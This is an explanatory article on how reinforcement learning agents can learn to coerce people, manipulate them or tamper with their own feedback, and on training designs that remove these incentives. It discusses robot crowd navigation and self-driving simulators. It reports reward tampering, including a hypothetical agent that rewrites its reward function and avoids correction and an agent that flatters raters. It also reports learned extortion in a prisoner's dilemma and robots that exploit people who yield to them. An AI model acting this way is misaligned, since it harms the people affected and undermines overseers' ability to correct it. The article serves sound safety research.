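# Removing an agent's influence on other people during training: what it prevents and what it costs

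## How training can teach an agent to coerce, and where the influence can be cut

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The result often depends on other people. A delivery robot crosses a crowd sooner if pedestrians move out of its way, and a news feed gets more clicks from readers whose tastes are easy to predict. The reward is the same whether the agent earns it by serving people or by making them yield, changing what they want, or distorting the judgements they give.

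Some remedies leave the task reward mostly unchanged and block the ways an agent can gain reward by influencing people. An *influence path* is a causal chain from the agent's action, through another person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or feedback, to the agent's reward. A *cut* is any change to the training environment, the feedback or the objective that stops reward from reaching the agent along such a path. Behaviour that would be rewarded only through that path then gets no reward, so training does not reinforce it.

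### Learning from reward

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem for a robot crossing a crowded room, and their version has all the standard parts. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment: the robot's position, velocity, heading and goal, and where each person is. The *action* is the velocity the robot picks next. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and it is the thing that training changes. After every action the people move too, by rules the robot does not know, and the robot receives a reward:

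- −20 for hitting a person;
- a penalty that grows from zero to about 0.6 as the gap to the nearest person shrinks from 25 centimetres to nothing;
- +10 for reaching the goal;
- otherwise, 2 points for each metre of progress.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … If γ is below 1, ten points for arriving add less to the return the later they come, so the agent has an incentive to arrive quickly even though the reward has no term for time.

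Suppose this robot faces a doorway with people standing in it. It can drive at them and arrive in 8 steps, or wait for them to clear and arrive in 20. With γ at 0.99 (all three numbers are illustrative), arriving is worth about 9.2 points by the fast route and 8.2 by the slow one. A collision on the fourth step would subtract about 19.2 points. On these terms alone, driving at people scores higher on average whenever the chance of hitting someone is below roughly 4%. If the simulated people always step aside, that chance is zero, and pushing works in every practice run. The penalty for coming close hardly helps, because a pedestrian who jumps back in time stays more than 25 centimetres away, and the robot loses no points for frightening them.

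Liu and colleagues expected this, so they made the simulated people blind to the robot, which might otherwise learn an "extremely aggressive policy" of forcing everyone to yield. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a paper on robots that estimate how wrong their predictions of pedestrians may be, tests how much such robots come to depend on people giving way. Robots trained among people who avoided them collided in 0.9% of test runs with similar people and in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored them. This is good evidence that the robots relied on people yielding, but weaker evidence of anything like bullying, because a robot that merely expected people to give way would also crash.

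### Coercion, manipulation and tampering

Whether a robot that drives at people *coerces* them depends on the definition of coercion. Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, requires the coercer to communicate a credible claim that something unwelcome will follow if the other person does not comply. A robot driving at someone in a doorway communicates no such claim, at least not in words. But that person faces the same kind of choice as the victim of a threat: they will be hit if they stay and left alone if they move. They could also ordinarily expect to stand in a doorway without being hit. Alan Wertheimer's later account adds that the threat must leave its target no reasonable choice but to give in. A broad definition based on this condition is the useful one for studying training: an agent coerces others when it gains by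 leaving them no acceptable choice but to give way.

Manipulation means gaining by changing what people believe, want or report, rather than by serving them. It works on people's minds without changing their options. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreement on what defines it. Some theorists say it bypasses reason, while others call it a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) analyzes manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A cut acts on the incentives, but does not by itself make an agent's influence open or harmless.

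Tampering with feedback instead targets the measure of success itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated. In one hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to learn whether people want it to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it scores more by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction. When the feedback comes from a person, an agent can influence the person and tamper with the feedback at the same time, for example by flattering a rater into giving a higher score.

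Most experiments in this field test forced yielding, changed preferences or corrupted feedback, and few test threats. The closest to a test of threats is a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent to work out its partner's strategy within a 100-round game and adapt to it. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it alone. The new agent learned to extort its partner without being programmed to. It used the partner's readiness to adapt to force it into unequal cooperation, and took the larger share of the reward. When Weis and colleagues trained two such extortionists against each other, both became more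 cooperative. This is indirect evidence about threats to people, because the victim was also a program and the threat lay only in the pattern of moves.

### A graph and a test

To say exactly when an agent has a reason to act through other people, researchers draw *causal influence diagrams*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define these as graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, for its utility (here, the reward) and for everything else that matters, joined by arrows that stand for causal influence. The arrows never form a loop. For the doorway three nodes are enough:

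```
action ────► other person ────► reward
   │                              ▲
   └──────────────────────────────┘
```

The lower arrow carries what the robot achieves by its own movement. The upper route is the influence path.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could change its score by setting that variable independently of everything else its action affects. Formally, let U be the total utility, X the variable, and X_d the value X would take if the agent chose action d. The incentive exists if, given what the agent observes, replacing X with X_d while keeping the agent's actual action fixed changes the expected value of U under every optimal policy.

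In the doorway example, if people always yield, the robot's best policy is to drive at the gap. The person steps aside, and arrival is worth 9.2. If the robot still drives but the person behaves as they would have had it waited, they stay put, the robot hits them, and the value falls to −19.2. Because the value changes, the robot has an instrumental control incentive over the person's movement. If the person cannot see the robot, they behave the same way whatever it does, so this substitution leaves the value unchanged and the robot has no such incentive.

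Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision (the choice of a whole policy can count as one) allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Here "allows" means that some choice of numbers for the diagram creates the incentive. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path doesn't show that the incentive exists in a particular case. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering uses diagrams only to show that an agent lacks a reason to tamper.

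The test has other limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*. The analyst has to know what causes what. The graph doesn't show how strong each effect is, so a feed that can barely sway its readers has the same diagram as one that can radicalise them. It also doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad. A robot that gets through sooner by playing a polite "excuse me" has the same path in the graph as one that gets through by charging at people.

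### Three places to cut

Designers can cut the agent's influence in the environment by building a training world where people do not respond to the agent. Some train robots in crowds that cannot see them, and others train cars against recorded traffic, which replays the same movements whatever the new car does. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) puts its robot among 20 simulated people who neither observe nor react to it, so that it cannot exploit their cooperation by driving aggressively.

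Designers can cut the agent's influence on its feedback by collecting judgements that the action being trained cannot affect. People may still respond to the agent as they like. In decoupled approval, the overseer judges an action other than the one the agent took. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) shows that standard algorithms have an incentive to tamper with a user's feedback, and that decoupled approval removes this incentive under a strong assumption about how the feedback is corrupted. Counterfactual rewards achieve a similar result by scoring an answer as if nobody had read it.

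Designers can also change the agent's objective while leaving its environment and judges as they are. A path-specific objective does not count the effects that an agent's actions have through their influence on people. For recommender systems, Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of on actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but is still rewarded for offering posts that the original user would like. This works only if the model predicts the original user's preferences. If its predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts, the system can again gain by changing the user's opinions. With language models, trainers can base the reward for each action only on an overseer's approval of that action, and not on anything from later steps, so the agent gets no credit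 for influencing people now to earn reward later.

The distinctions between these places depend partly on how the methods are described. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval, counterfactual rewards and the frozen model of a user's preferences as versions of one operation, which computes the reward after replacing the state that the agent could have influenced with the state that would have come about under some default behaviour.

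### Incentive, influence and ability

A cut removes an incentive to influence people, but it does not guarantee that the agent will have no influence on them or be unable to influence them.

An agent can influence people without any incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users grew fonder of the topics the system showed them, and removing the system's incentive to change their tastes slowed this drift but didn't stop it. Even a system that picked topics at random changed tastes somewhat. The safety of removing an incentive therefore depends on how *stable* the thing being protected is, meaning how unlikely it is to be harmed by an agent with no reason to influence it.

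Telling an agent to avoid influence is a different approach. An agent penalized whenever a user's tastes change has a reason to control those tastes by keeping them fixed, so it may work against changes the user would have made on their own.

An agent's ability to influence people depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and it affects the agent's incentives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a system with little power over people will usually gain little by trying to change them, while one that can sway them easily will often gain from doing so. A simulated crowd that cannot see the robot removes this ability, but only while the simulation runs. On a real pavement, the robot can frighten people. They are protected because its policy was trained where frightening people brought no extra reward, and that protection lapses if the developers keep training it on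 the same reward among people who do step back.

### The general cost

Real people respond to an agent, so an agent trained as though they did not may misjudge them in use. This *deployment mismatch* is an inherent drawback of cutting the agent's influence in the training environment. The robot may wait for a gap that would have opened if it had edged forward, or take a long way around a group that would have parted.

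How much a robot's performance suffers when it trains without influence on people has to be measured, and the early evidence is better than one might expect. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* ran the same test on robots trained among people who ignored them as on the robots trained among yielding people. The robots trained among people who ignored them collided in 2.9% of runs when people ignored them and in 0.08% when people avoided them. In the second case, they collided less often than the robots trained among yielding people. But the comparison covers only collisions and successes, and a run counts as a success if the robot arrives within 50 seconds, so a robot isn't penalized for being needlessly slow within that limit. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) also changes how people behave between training and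 evaluation. Its pedestrians are unaware of the robot during training, which the paper calls "ghost mode", and react to it during evaluation.

In other settings, removing an agent's influence on its partner may defeat the whole purpose of the interaction. If the adapting partner in the prisoner's dilemma is replaced with one whose moves are fixed in advance, the agent gains nothing from extortion. But it also loses its reason to cooperate, because defecting scores higher in every round against a partner who cannot respond.

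If the influence is cut from the feedback or the objective, the agent still trains among people who react to it, so it can learn to predict what they will do. It is more likely to misjudge how much their reactions are worth. To exclude an effect from the calculation, designers must specify a *baseline*, which is what they assume would happen to other people instead. If the baseline is poor, the agent optimises for assumed people who differ from the real ones.

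## Robots trained in simulated crowds that cannot see them

Robots that learn to cross crowds usually start in simulation, and CrowdNav is one of the most widely used simulators. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) built it as a flat world in which the people and the robot are discs. The pedestrians start on a circle with a 4-metre radius and walk to the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle. The robot has to get across as well. It chooses among 80 velocities (five speeds in each of 16 directions), earns 1 point for arriving and loses a quarter of a point for a collision. Later versions put 20 people in a square 12 metres across and have them change destination on the way.

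The simulator's designer has to decide how the simulated people respond to the robot. In the *visible* setting, they avoid it as they avoid one another. In the *invisible* setting, they still avoid one another but walk as though the robot were not there, so it has no influence on them during training.

### How the pedestrians avoid one another

The simulated people usually follow a fixed rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). For each pair of walkers on course to collide, the rule finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. Each walker makes half of that change and assumes the other will make the rest. A walker with several neighbours has a limit on its velocity from each of them, and takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it would choose if it were alone.

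The rule works only if both sides follow it. If one walker ignores the other, the second still makes only half the correction at each step and can run out of room. Chen and colleagues saw this when they steered the robot itself with ORCA in 500 test crossings per setting. The robot arrived safely in 99% of crossings when people could see it and in 43% when they could not. Their best learned policy scored 100% in both settings, so a robot can learn to cross safely even when people don't make their half of the correction, at least in a crowd of this size.

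### From a test condition to a safeguard

Chen and colleagues made the robot invisible to test how well it anticipated people's movements, not to keep it from forcing people out of its way. If nobody reacts to the robot, every method being compared faces the same crowd walking the same paths. They described the visible setting as more realistic. In the invisible runs they also dropped the penalty for coming uncomfortably close, so the robot could pass people at any distance short of contact without being penalized.

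Two years later Liu and colleagues trained their robot with simulated people who could not see it, because it might otherwise learn to force everyone to yield. Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023) wrote in *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards* that a robot in this setting has to carry out every avoidance manoeuvre entirely by itself.

Both ideas are still in use. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) hides its robot from crowds of 5 and 20 people so that it does not learn to force them aside, and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives much the same reason. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) hides the robot during training so that it takes full responsibility for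 avoiding people, but makes it visible during testing for more realism.

Preventing bullying concerns what the robot would learn to do to people, while assigning responsibility concerns what it would learn to expect of them. Invisible training deals with both problems at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them a given robot would have had.

Making a robot invisible to simulated people does not make it considerate either. The people never react to it, so the robot is penalised for passing very close to someone only if the designers add a penalty. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* combines its "ghost mode" with penalties of this kind. When a person is within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree cone ahead, the robot receives a small reward for nearly stopping and a penalty for driving on, and both grow as the person gets closer. The paper also penalises the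 robot for entering anyone's personal space, and the penalty is larger if it does so at speed.

People in ghost mode cannot see the robot and will walk into it, so the same paper adjusts the penalty for collisions. The robot loses 50 points for driving into someone in front of it, but only 3.5 if it had practically stopped or if the person came from the side or from behind. If every collision carried the same penalty, the robot would lose many points for accidents that pedestrians who could see it would normally prevent.

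### What happens when nobody steps aside

If robots trained in visible crowds come to depend on other people's cooperation, they should fail when those people stop cooperating. The collision rates given earlier from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* support this prediction. During training, the paper's method also limits how much the robot may intrude over a whole run on the space around people and the places they are about to occupy.

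Three robots trained in each kind of crowd, each from a different random seed. Each of the six was then tested in both kinds of crowd, with five batches of 250 runs in each, giving 3,750 runs for each combination of training and test crowd. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal within 50 seconds without a collision, with the standard deviation.

| | Tested where people ignore the robot | Tested where people avoid the robot |
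|---|---|---|
| **Trained where people ignore the robot** | 96.93% ± 0.68 | 99.92% ± 0.14 |
| **Trained where people avoid the robot** | 50.48% ± 0.49 | 99.07% ± 0.76 |

Robots trained in crowds that could not see them did better than robots trained in crowds that could, even among people who avoided them. This is probably because such a robot plans to do all the avoiding itself, so when pedestrians also move out of the way, there is extra room between them.

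The method includes a limit on intrusion, but robots trained in crowds that could see them still relied on others. This makes sense because once someone has turned away, neither they nor the place they are about to be is in the robot's path, so a robot that gets people to turn away early stays within its limit.

The test does not measure how much the robot inconveniences pedestrians, so a robot that slips through a gap gets the same score as one that scatters twenty people. It also compares two extremes, simulated people who always cooperate and simulated people who never do.

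*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same navigation method and added a crowd in which half the people ignored the robot, running 1,250 episodes in each kind of crowd. The robot trained among people who avoided it succeeded in 99.20% of runs when everyone avoided it, 82.40% when half the crowd ignored it, and 59.52% when everyone ignored it. The robot trained among people who ignored it succeeded in more than 97% of runs in all three crowds. Because the method and the simulator are the same, the agreement shows that the result is repeatable but is little evidence about other kinds of robot.

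How simulated people react to a robot may matter as much as whether they react. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained some robots among pedestrians who replayed their movements from videos whatever the robot did, and others among pedestrians who reacted. The robots trained on replay did well even when people reacted to them in testing. Robots trained among pedestrians driven by a social-force rule, which treats people as objects that push one another away, did substantially worse. But robots trained among pedestrians driven by Trajectron++, a model that predicts human movement from data, did about as well as those trained on replay. These results fit the idea that robots exploit defects in crude pedestrian rules better than the idea that reactive crowds always make robots worse, though the comparison does not test the first explanation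 directly.

### What the robot never learns about people

The deployment mismatch shows in how far these robots travel. Santjoko and colleagues tested their robots among people who made way, and the one trained in a non-reacting crowd travelled an average of 16.19 metres to its goal, compared with 10.66 metres for the one trained among reacting people. It also took about 50% longer, at 16.24 seconds compared with 10.69.

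The cautious robot's average path was 16.52 metres when everyone ignored it and only 33 centimetres shorter when everyone made way. People opened gaps for the robot, but it still drove round the people. Its training had given it no reason to treat a person who steps aside differently from one who happens to turn.

Some of the detour comes from the strict limit on intrusion that both robots trained under, which is enough by itself to slow a robot. When *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* tripled the limit for robots that the crowd could not see, the average journey fell from 18.5 seconds to 13.0. The success rate also fell, from 96.96% to 93.76%, and the share of time the robot spent in places people were about to occupy rose from 2.7% to 7.3%. Designers who find such a robot too timid can therefore loosen the limit to recover some speed, without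 training it around people who yield, but it will collide more often.

A robot trained this way also has no reason to signal. People slow down early, angle their shoulders or drift to one side to show which way they mean to pass, and these cues work only on someone who can see them. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) studies the "sidewalk salsa", in which two people who meet head on keep dodging to the same side. Its robot trained with a simulated pedestrian that responded to it, and the robot learned to give useful cues about its direction. In a crowd that cannot see the robot, such cues would earn no reward, so this training removes a harmless kind of influence along with the bullying.

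### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause objected to planning as though nobody will cooperate before CrowdNav existed. Their 2010 paper, *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the *freezing robot problem*. A planner predicts where each person may go and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. In a dense crowd the predictions soon cover the whole floor, so every path looks unsafe and the robot stops or takes a needless detour, although a person in the same spot would get through.

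Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction would not solve the problem, even though it narrows down where each person might be, because in a dense enough crowd there may be no free path even for a planner that knows exactly where everyone is heading. Suppose a row of people is walking towards a robot 40 centimetres wide, with gaps of 30 centimetres between them. The robot cannot pass if they all keep their course, but if the two nearest people each move aside by 10 centimetres, the gap between them grows to 50 centimetres and the robot fits. People get through crowds by making room for one another, which Trautman and Krause called joint collision avoidance. They concluded that a robot should expect people to make room for it too when it plans its path. Their method predicts everyone's paths together, including the robot's, and includes a term that gives a low probability to paths that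 nearly collide.

This objection applies directly to invisible training, which teaches a robot that nobody will ever shift by those 10 centimetres. Its defenders can answer that the robots seldom freeze in practice. Santjoko and colleagues' cautious robot reached its goal in all 1,250 runs among people who made way, and in 97.2% of runs among people who did not.

But these simulated crowds are not very dense. Twenty people in a square of 12 by 12 metres have about 7 square metres each, so there is usually a gap. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* found that the usual benchmark has no walls and that robots were leaving the square to get past the crowd. They did so in 16.1% of successful runs by CrowdNav++, a well-known learned method, and in 19.8% of those by the paper's own robot. When leaving the square was counted as a collision, CrowdNav++'s success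 rate fell from the reported 87.0% to 74.5%, even after retraining under the new rule. The older success rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a robot trained among people who cannot see it could get down a walled station corridor at rush hour.

Freezing does appear as simulated crowds grow. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) tested a version of Chen and colleagues' learned policy that could only avoid people. The robot ran out of time in 0.2% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 3.2% with 10 and 15.8% with 15. With 20 pedestrians, timeouts fell to 11.6% of runs, but collisions rose to 18.4%.

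### Letting people react and charging for the disturbance

Nishimura and Yonetani addressed this problem by letting the robot beep, which makes nearby pedestrians in front of it turn away. Each beep carries a penalty, which is larger the closer the nearest person is. The robot also loses points, at a higher rate per metre, for coming too close without beeping, so it scores better by beeping than by crowding someone. The reward for arriving shrinks the longer the robot takes, which gives it a reason to beep when a detour would be long.

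Navigating a crowd has been described as a social dilemma for a robot. The robot and the crowd both do well if each gives way some of the time, but the robot has an incentive to make people move aside every time because it then arrives sooner. If it does this too often, the flow of people breaks down and nobody has room to move aside.

In the densest crowd, with 20 people, the beeping robot succeeded in 90.6% of runs and never ran out of time, while the robot that could only avoid people succeeded in 70.0%. With 10 people, the beeping robot lost this advantage, succeeding in 90.4% of runs compared with 92.2% for the other robot, and colliding in 8.6% compared with 4.6%. This roughly fits Trautman and Krause's argument, since asking people to make room helps only when there is too little room.

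The simulated pedestrians react to the beep according to a simplified version of a rule for how panicked people run from a threat, which makes the beep look less like a polite request. Whether a real beep is a request or a threat would depend on the robot's size and speed, and on whether it would stop for someone who didn't move.

Newer work varies how much the simulated people react to the robot. In *SNAP* (2026), pedestrians slow down for the robot with a set probability, and the robot is penalized for getting close to any it can see. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes people who adapt to the robot with people who ignore it, and measures how often the robot comes within a safe distance of someone. In crowds like these, a robot cannot count on any particular person to yield, but it can still gain by pushing ahead if enough people yield.

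A penalty for disturbing people has to be the right size and measure the right thing. In the doorway example earlier, driving at people earned the robot about one point more than waiting, so the penalty for frightening them must be larger than that to deter it. Most of these penalties also depend on distance, so, like the one in that example, they miss people who jump clear in time. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* comes closer to measuring the effect on people by training a second robot to minimise the risk that the pedestrian perceives. A simulator could also run each scene twice, with and without the robot, and penalise the robot for the difference in where everyone walked. This would measure the disturbance directly, but its accuracy would depend on how realistic the simulated people are.

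When simulated people cannot see the robot, it cannot disturb them, so training needs no penalty for disturbance. Training also doesn't need a model of how people react to robots. A robot trained in a crowd that reacts to it can learn to exploit errors in such a model.

### Working out who will give way

Santjoko and colleagues tried to keep the caution and recover the lost efficiency. They first trained a robot among people who ignored it and froze the result. They then let people react and trained a small adjustment on top of it. In use, the robot's settings are

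θ = θ₀ + κ·Δθ

where θ₀ is the frozen cautious policy, Δθ is the adjustment, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. A separate program watches how each person has moved over the last two seconds and estimates the probability that they are responding to the robot. κ is roughly the average of these estimates, with more weight on people who are near and straight ahead. Among people who seem to take no notice, κ falls towards 0 and the robot behaves as it did in the non-reacting crowd.

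The next table compares this robot with three others that use the same basic method. The first column of figures shows how safe each robot is when nobody helps it, and the second shows how much each benefits when everybody helps.

| Training | Success when everyone ignores the robot | Average path when everyone makes way |
|---|---|---|
| Only among people who ignore it | 97.20% | 16.19 m |
| Only among people who make way | 59.52% | 10.66 m |
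| Among a range of crowds | 91.92% | 13.92 m |
| Cautious policy with estimated adjustment | 95.52% | 11.01 m |

Estimating who will react recovers nearly all of the lost efficiency and lowers the success rate by less than two percentage points. Training on a range of crowds is simpler, but the robot is less efficient and succeeds less often. The estimates of who will react are far from perfect. When everyone ignored the robot, the program misclassified people as responding 12.6% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of mistake.

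However, this method partly undoes the protection against coercion that comes from removing the robot's influence during training. The robot learns the adjustment among people who yield, where pushing benefits it, and then uses it on people it expects to yield. Santjoko and colleagues describe the robot as moving more assertively near reactive pedestrians. That may only mean that it takes gaps people are happy to offer, but it would look the same if the robot had learned whom it could push around. Readers cannot determine which is happening from success rates or path lengths.

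### Trials among real people

There is little evidence from outside the simulator. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* trained a robot among simulated people who couldn't see it, then tested it on a large outdoor terrace without further training. In one encounter, a person was about to cross the robot's path, and the robot slowed down, turned towards the space behind them and passed once they had gone by. The paper describes encounters like this one but doesn't count how many were successful. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* also moved its policy directly from simulation to a real robot, and reports that the robot drove smoothly and considerately among people indoors.

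Santjoko and colleagues compared policies on a real robot, mostly with virtual pedestrians, two of whom made way while one did not. The adjustable robot arrived in all 30 of its trials, while the robot trained only among people who made way arrived in 23 of 30. The adjustable robot's path was also 26.3% shorter than the cautious robot's. They told the robot in advance who would react, so these trials tested how well it adjusted, not how well it could estimate this for itself. In the demonstrations with real people, participants were instructed either to yield or to keep walking.

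None of this shows which kind of crowd is more realistic. One argument for the invisible setting is that people looking at their phones may not notice a robot. *HiCrowd* (2026) makes a similar point about small robots, which people may overlook. It therefore tests its robot among both recorded pedestrians, who never react to it, and simulated ones, who do. The test with recorded pedestrians shows whether the robot can reach its goal without anyone making way for it.

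Santjoko and colleagues also used recordings of real pedestrians near a moving robot. Of the 226 people whose behaviour is labelled, 149 were neutral towards the robot, 59 avoided it and 18 were drawn to it. This rough count probably understates how many people would make room for a robot, because each label covers a person's whole walk, and someone who was never in the robot's way had no reason to avoid it. The large neutral group is therefore weaker support for training among people who take no notice of the robot than it first appears. Neither kind of training includes people who are drawn to the robot, because pedestrians in CrowdNav either avoid it or ignore it.

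## Self-driving cars trained against recorded traffic

Most research simulators for self-driving cars now start from recordings of real roads. A car fitted with sensors drives through a city, and software later works out where every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian was at each moment. The simulator rebuilds the scene and puts the car being trained in place of the recording car. In *log replay*, everyone else repeats their recorded movements whatever the trained car does. If the trained car stops in the middle of a junction, a van whose recorded path crosses that spot will drive straight through the car.

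Log replay prevents the trained car from influencing other drivers, just as making a robot invisible to a simulated crowd prevents it from influencing pedestrians. But unlike the simulated pedestrians, the recorded drivers were reacting to the car that recorded them. Suppose a driver on a motorway slowed down to let the recording car merge. In replay, that driver slows at the same moment in every run, even if the trained car never signals. The trained car can therefore learn to expect gaps that drivers opened for another car, even though nothing it does can open one.

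### Why developers use replay

Developers mostly choose replay because it is realistic and easy. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They value replay because it recreates what happened almost perfectly. It also needs no theory of how people drive. They don't mention preventing the car from learning to bully other drivers as a reason, so that protection is a by-product. A developer who later switches to reactive traffic to make the simulation more lifelike may remove the protection without noticing.

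nuPlan's own reactive mode is a curious halfway case. Its vehicles respond to the trained car, but its pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered them often uncooperative and hard to model. A car trained in this mode could learn to push in front of drivers, but it would get no reward for making pedestrians jump back.

### Cars that react

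Reactive vehicles in these simulators usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from traffic physics that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap in front of it:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would like, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and δ, usually 4, sets how quickly the acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car speeds up to v₀. When the gap is smaller than the driver wants, the last term makes the acceleration negative and the car brakes.

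Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, give their simulated drivers a desired speed of 25 metres per second, a maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s², and a desired gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel. At 20 metres per second, behind a car going equally fast, the desired gap is 32 metres. If the actual gap is 100 metres, the simulated driver accelerates at 0.36 m/s². If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the simulated driver brakes at 1.44 m/s². It does this every time, whoever cuts in, and never sounds the horn or closes the gap in retaliation, so a car learning by trial and error in such traffic will learn that cutting in works.

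IDM cars respond only to what is directly ahead of them in their lane. To get richer reactions, some researchers train the surrounding traffic on recordings to predict how human drivers would respond to the trained car's latest actions. Others use *self-play*, in which one policy learns while driving every car in the scene. Both methods still let the trained car influence the other cars during training. In self-play, the other cars also improve as the policy does, so they can all settle into habits that no outside driver shares.

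### Relying on other drivers to brake

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the difference in *Waymax*, a simulator that Waymo and Google DeepMind built on nine-second recordings. They trained one set of cars against replayed traffic and another against IDM traffic, then tested each set against both kinds of traffic. The table shows the share of test runs with a collision, averaged over three training runs.

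| | Tested against replayed cars | Tested against IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained against replayed cars** | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| **Trained against IDM cars** | 25.15% | 6.50% |

Cars trained among IDM traffic collided almost four times as often once the other cars stopped braking for them. Fu and colleagues think the trained cars had exploited the IDM drivers, which brake to avoid a crash and so give the trained cars less reason to avoid one themselves. Some of the collisions in the first column shouldn't count against the trained car, since a real driver would have braked. But cars trained on replay faced the same traffic, which didn't brake for them either, and collided about a third as often as the cars trained among IDM traffic.

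The pattern matches the one for robots in crowds, and it is weak evidence of bullying for the same reason. The reward in this experiment penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for arriving or getting ahead, so the cars had no reason to force anyone aside to save time. They did learn to rely on other drivers to brake. If the reward also included progress, such a car could gain time by making other drivers brake.

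Self-play produces a similar dependence at a much larger scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which tests a driving policy among several kinds of traffic. Its harder half consists of 1,000 recorded scenes with dense traffic, merges, blocked lanes and similar conflicts. A policy scores zero in any scene where it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and keeping to its lane.

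On these scenes, the self-play policy averaged 59.45 among copies of itself and 37.07 among replayed cars, where it also caused the most collisions. Over 100 billion training steps, its collision rate among copies of itself stayed near zero, while its rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily fall.

Much of the drop seems to come from the policy encountering driving it has never seen, not just from lost cooperation. The same policy scored only 40.14 among cars trained to drive slowly and keep wide gaps, even though those cars react to it. Conversely, a model that had learned to drive by copying the recordings got its best score, 38.29, among replayed cars. A score against replay therefore partly measures how familiar a policy is with recorded human driving.

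GigaFlow, a large self-play system, avoids the narrowness by giving each simulated car a different mix of rewards, so that timid and pushy drivers share the road. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this highly effective but also consider it to require a lot of training, since GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Cars can still gain from pushing despite this variety, as in the mixed crowds of pedestrians.

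### Training on replay alone

Replay may avoid the dependence that reactive traffic teaches, but a planner trained on it might drive poorly among drivers who do respond. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small neural network entirely on replay, then tested it on nuPlan with both replayed and reactive traffic. The table compares it with four leading planners that learned by imitating human drivers.

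| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 | 3.87 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 7.12 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 7.07 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 76.95 | 7.32 |
| PLUTO | 88.89 | 78.11 | 10.78 |

When the traffic began to react, DriveMLP's score fell about half as much as that of its best rival. On another nuPlan test set, its score rose slightly, from 86.38 to 87.06. A car trained on replayed traffic can therefore still cope with drivers who respond, at least when those drivers follow the IDM rule.

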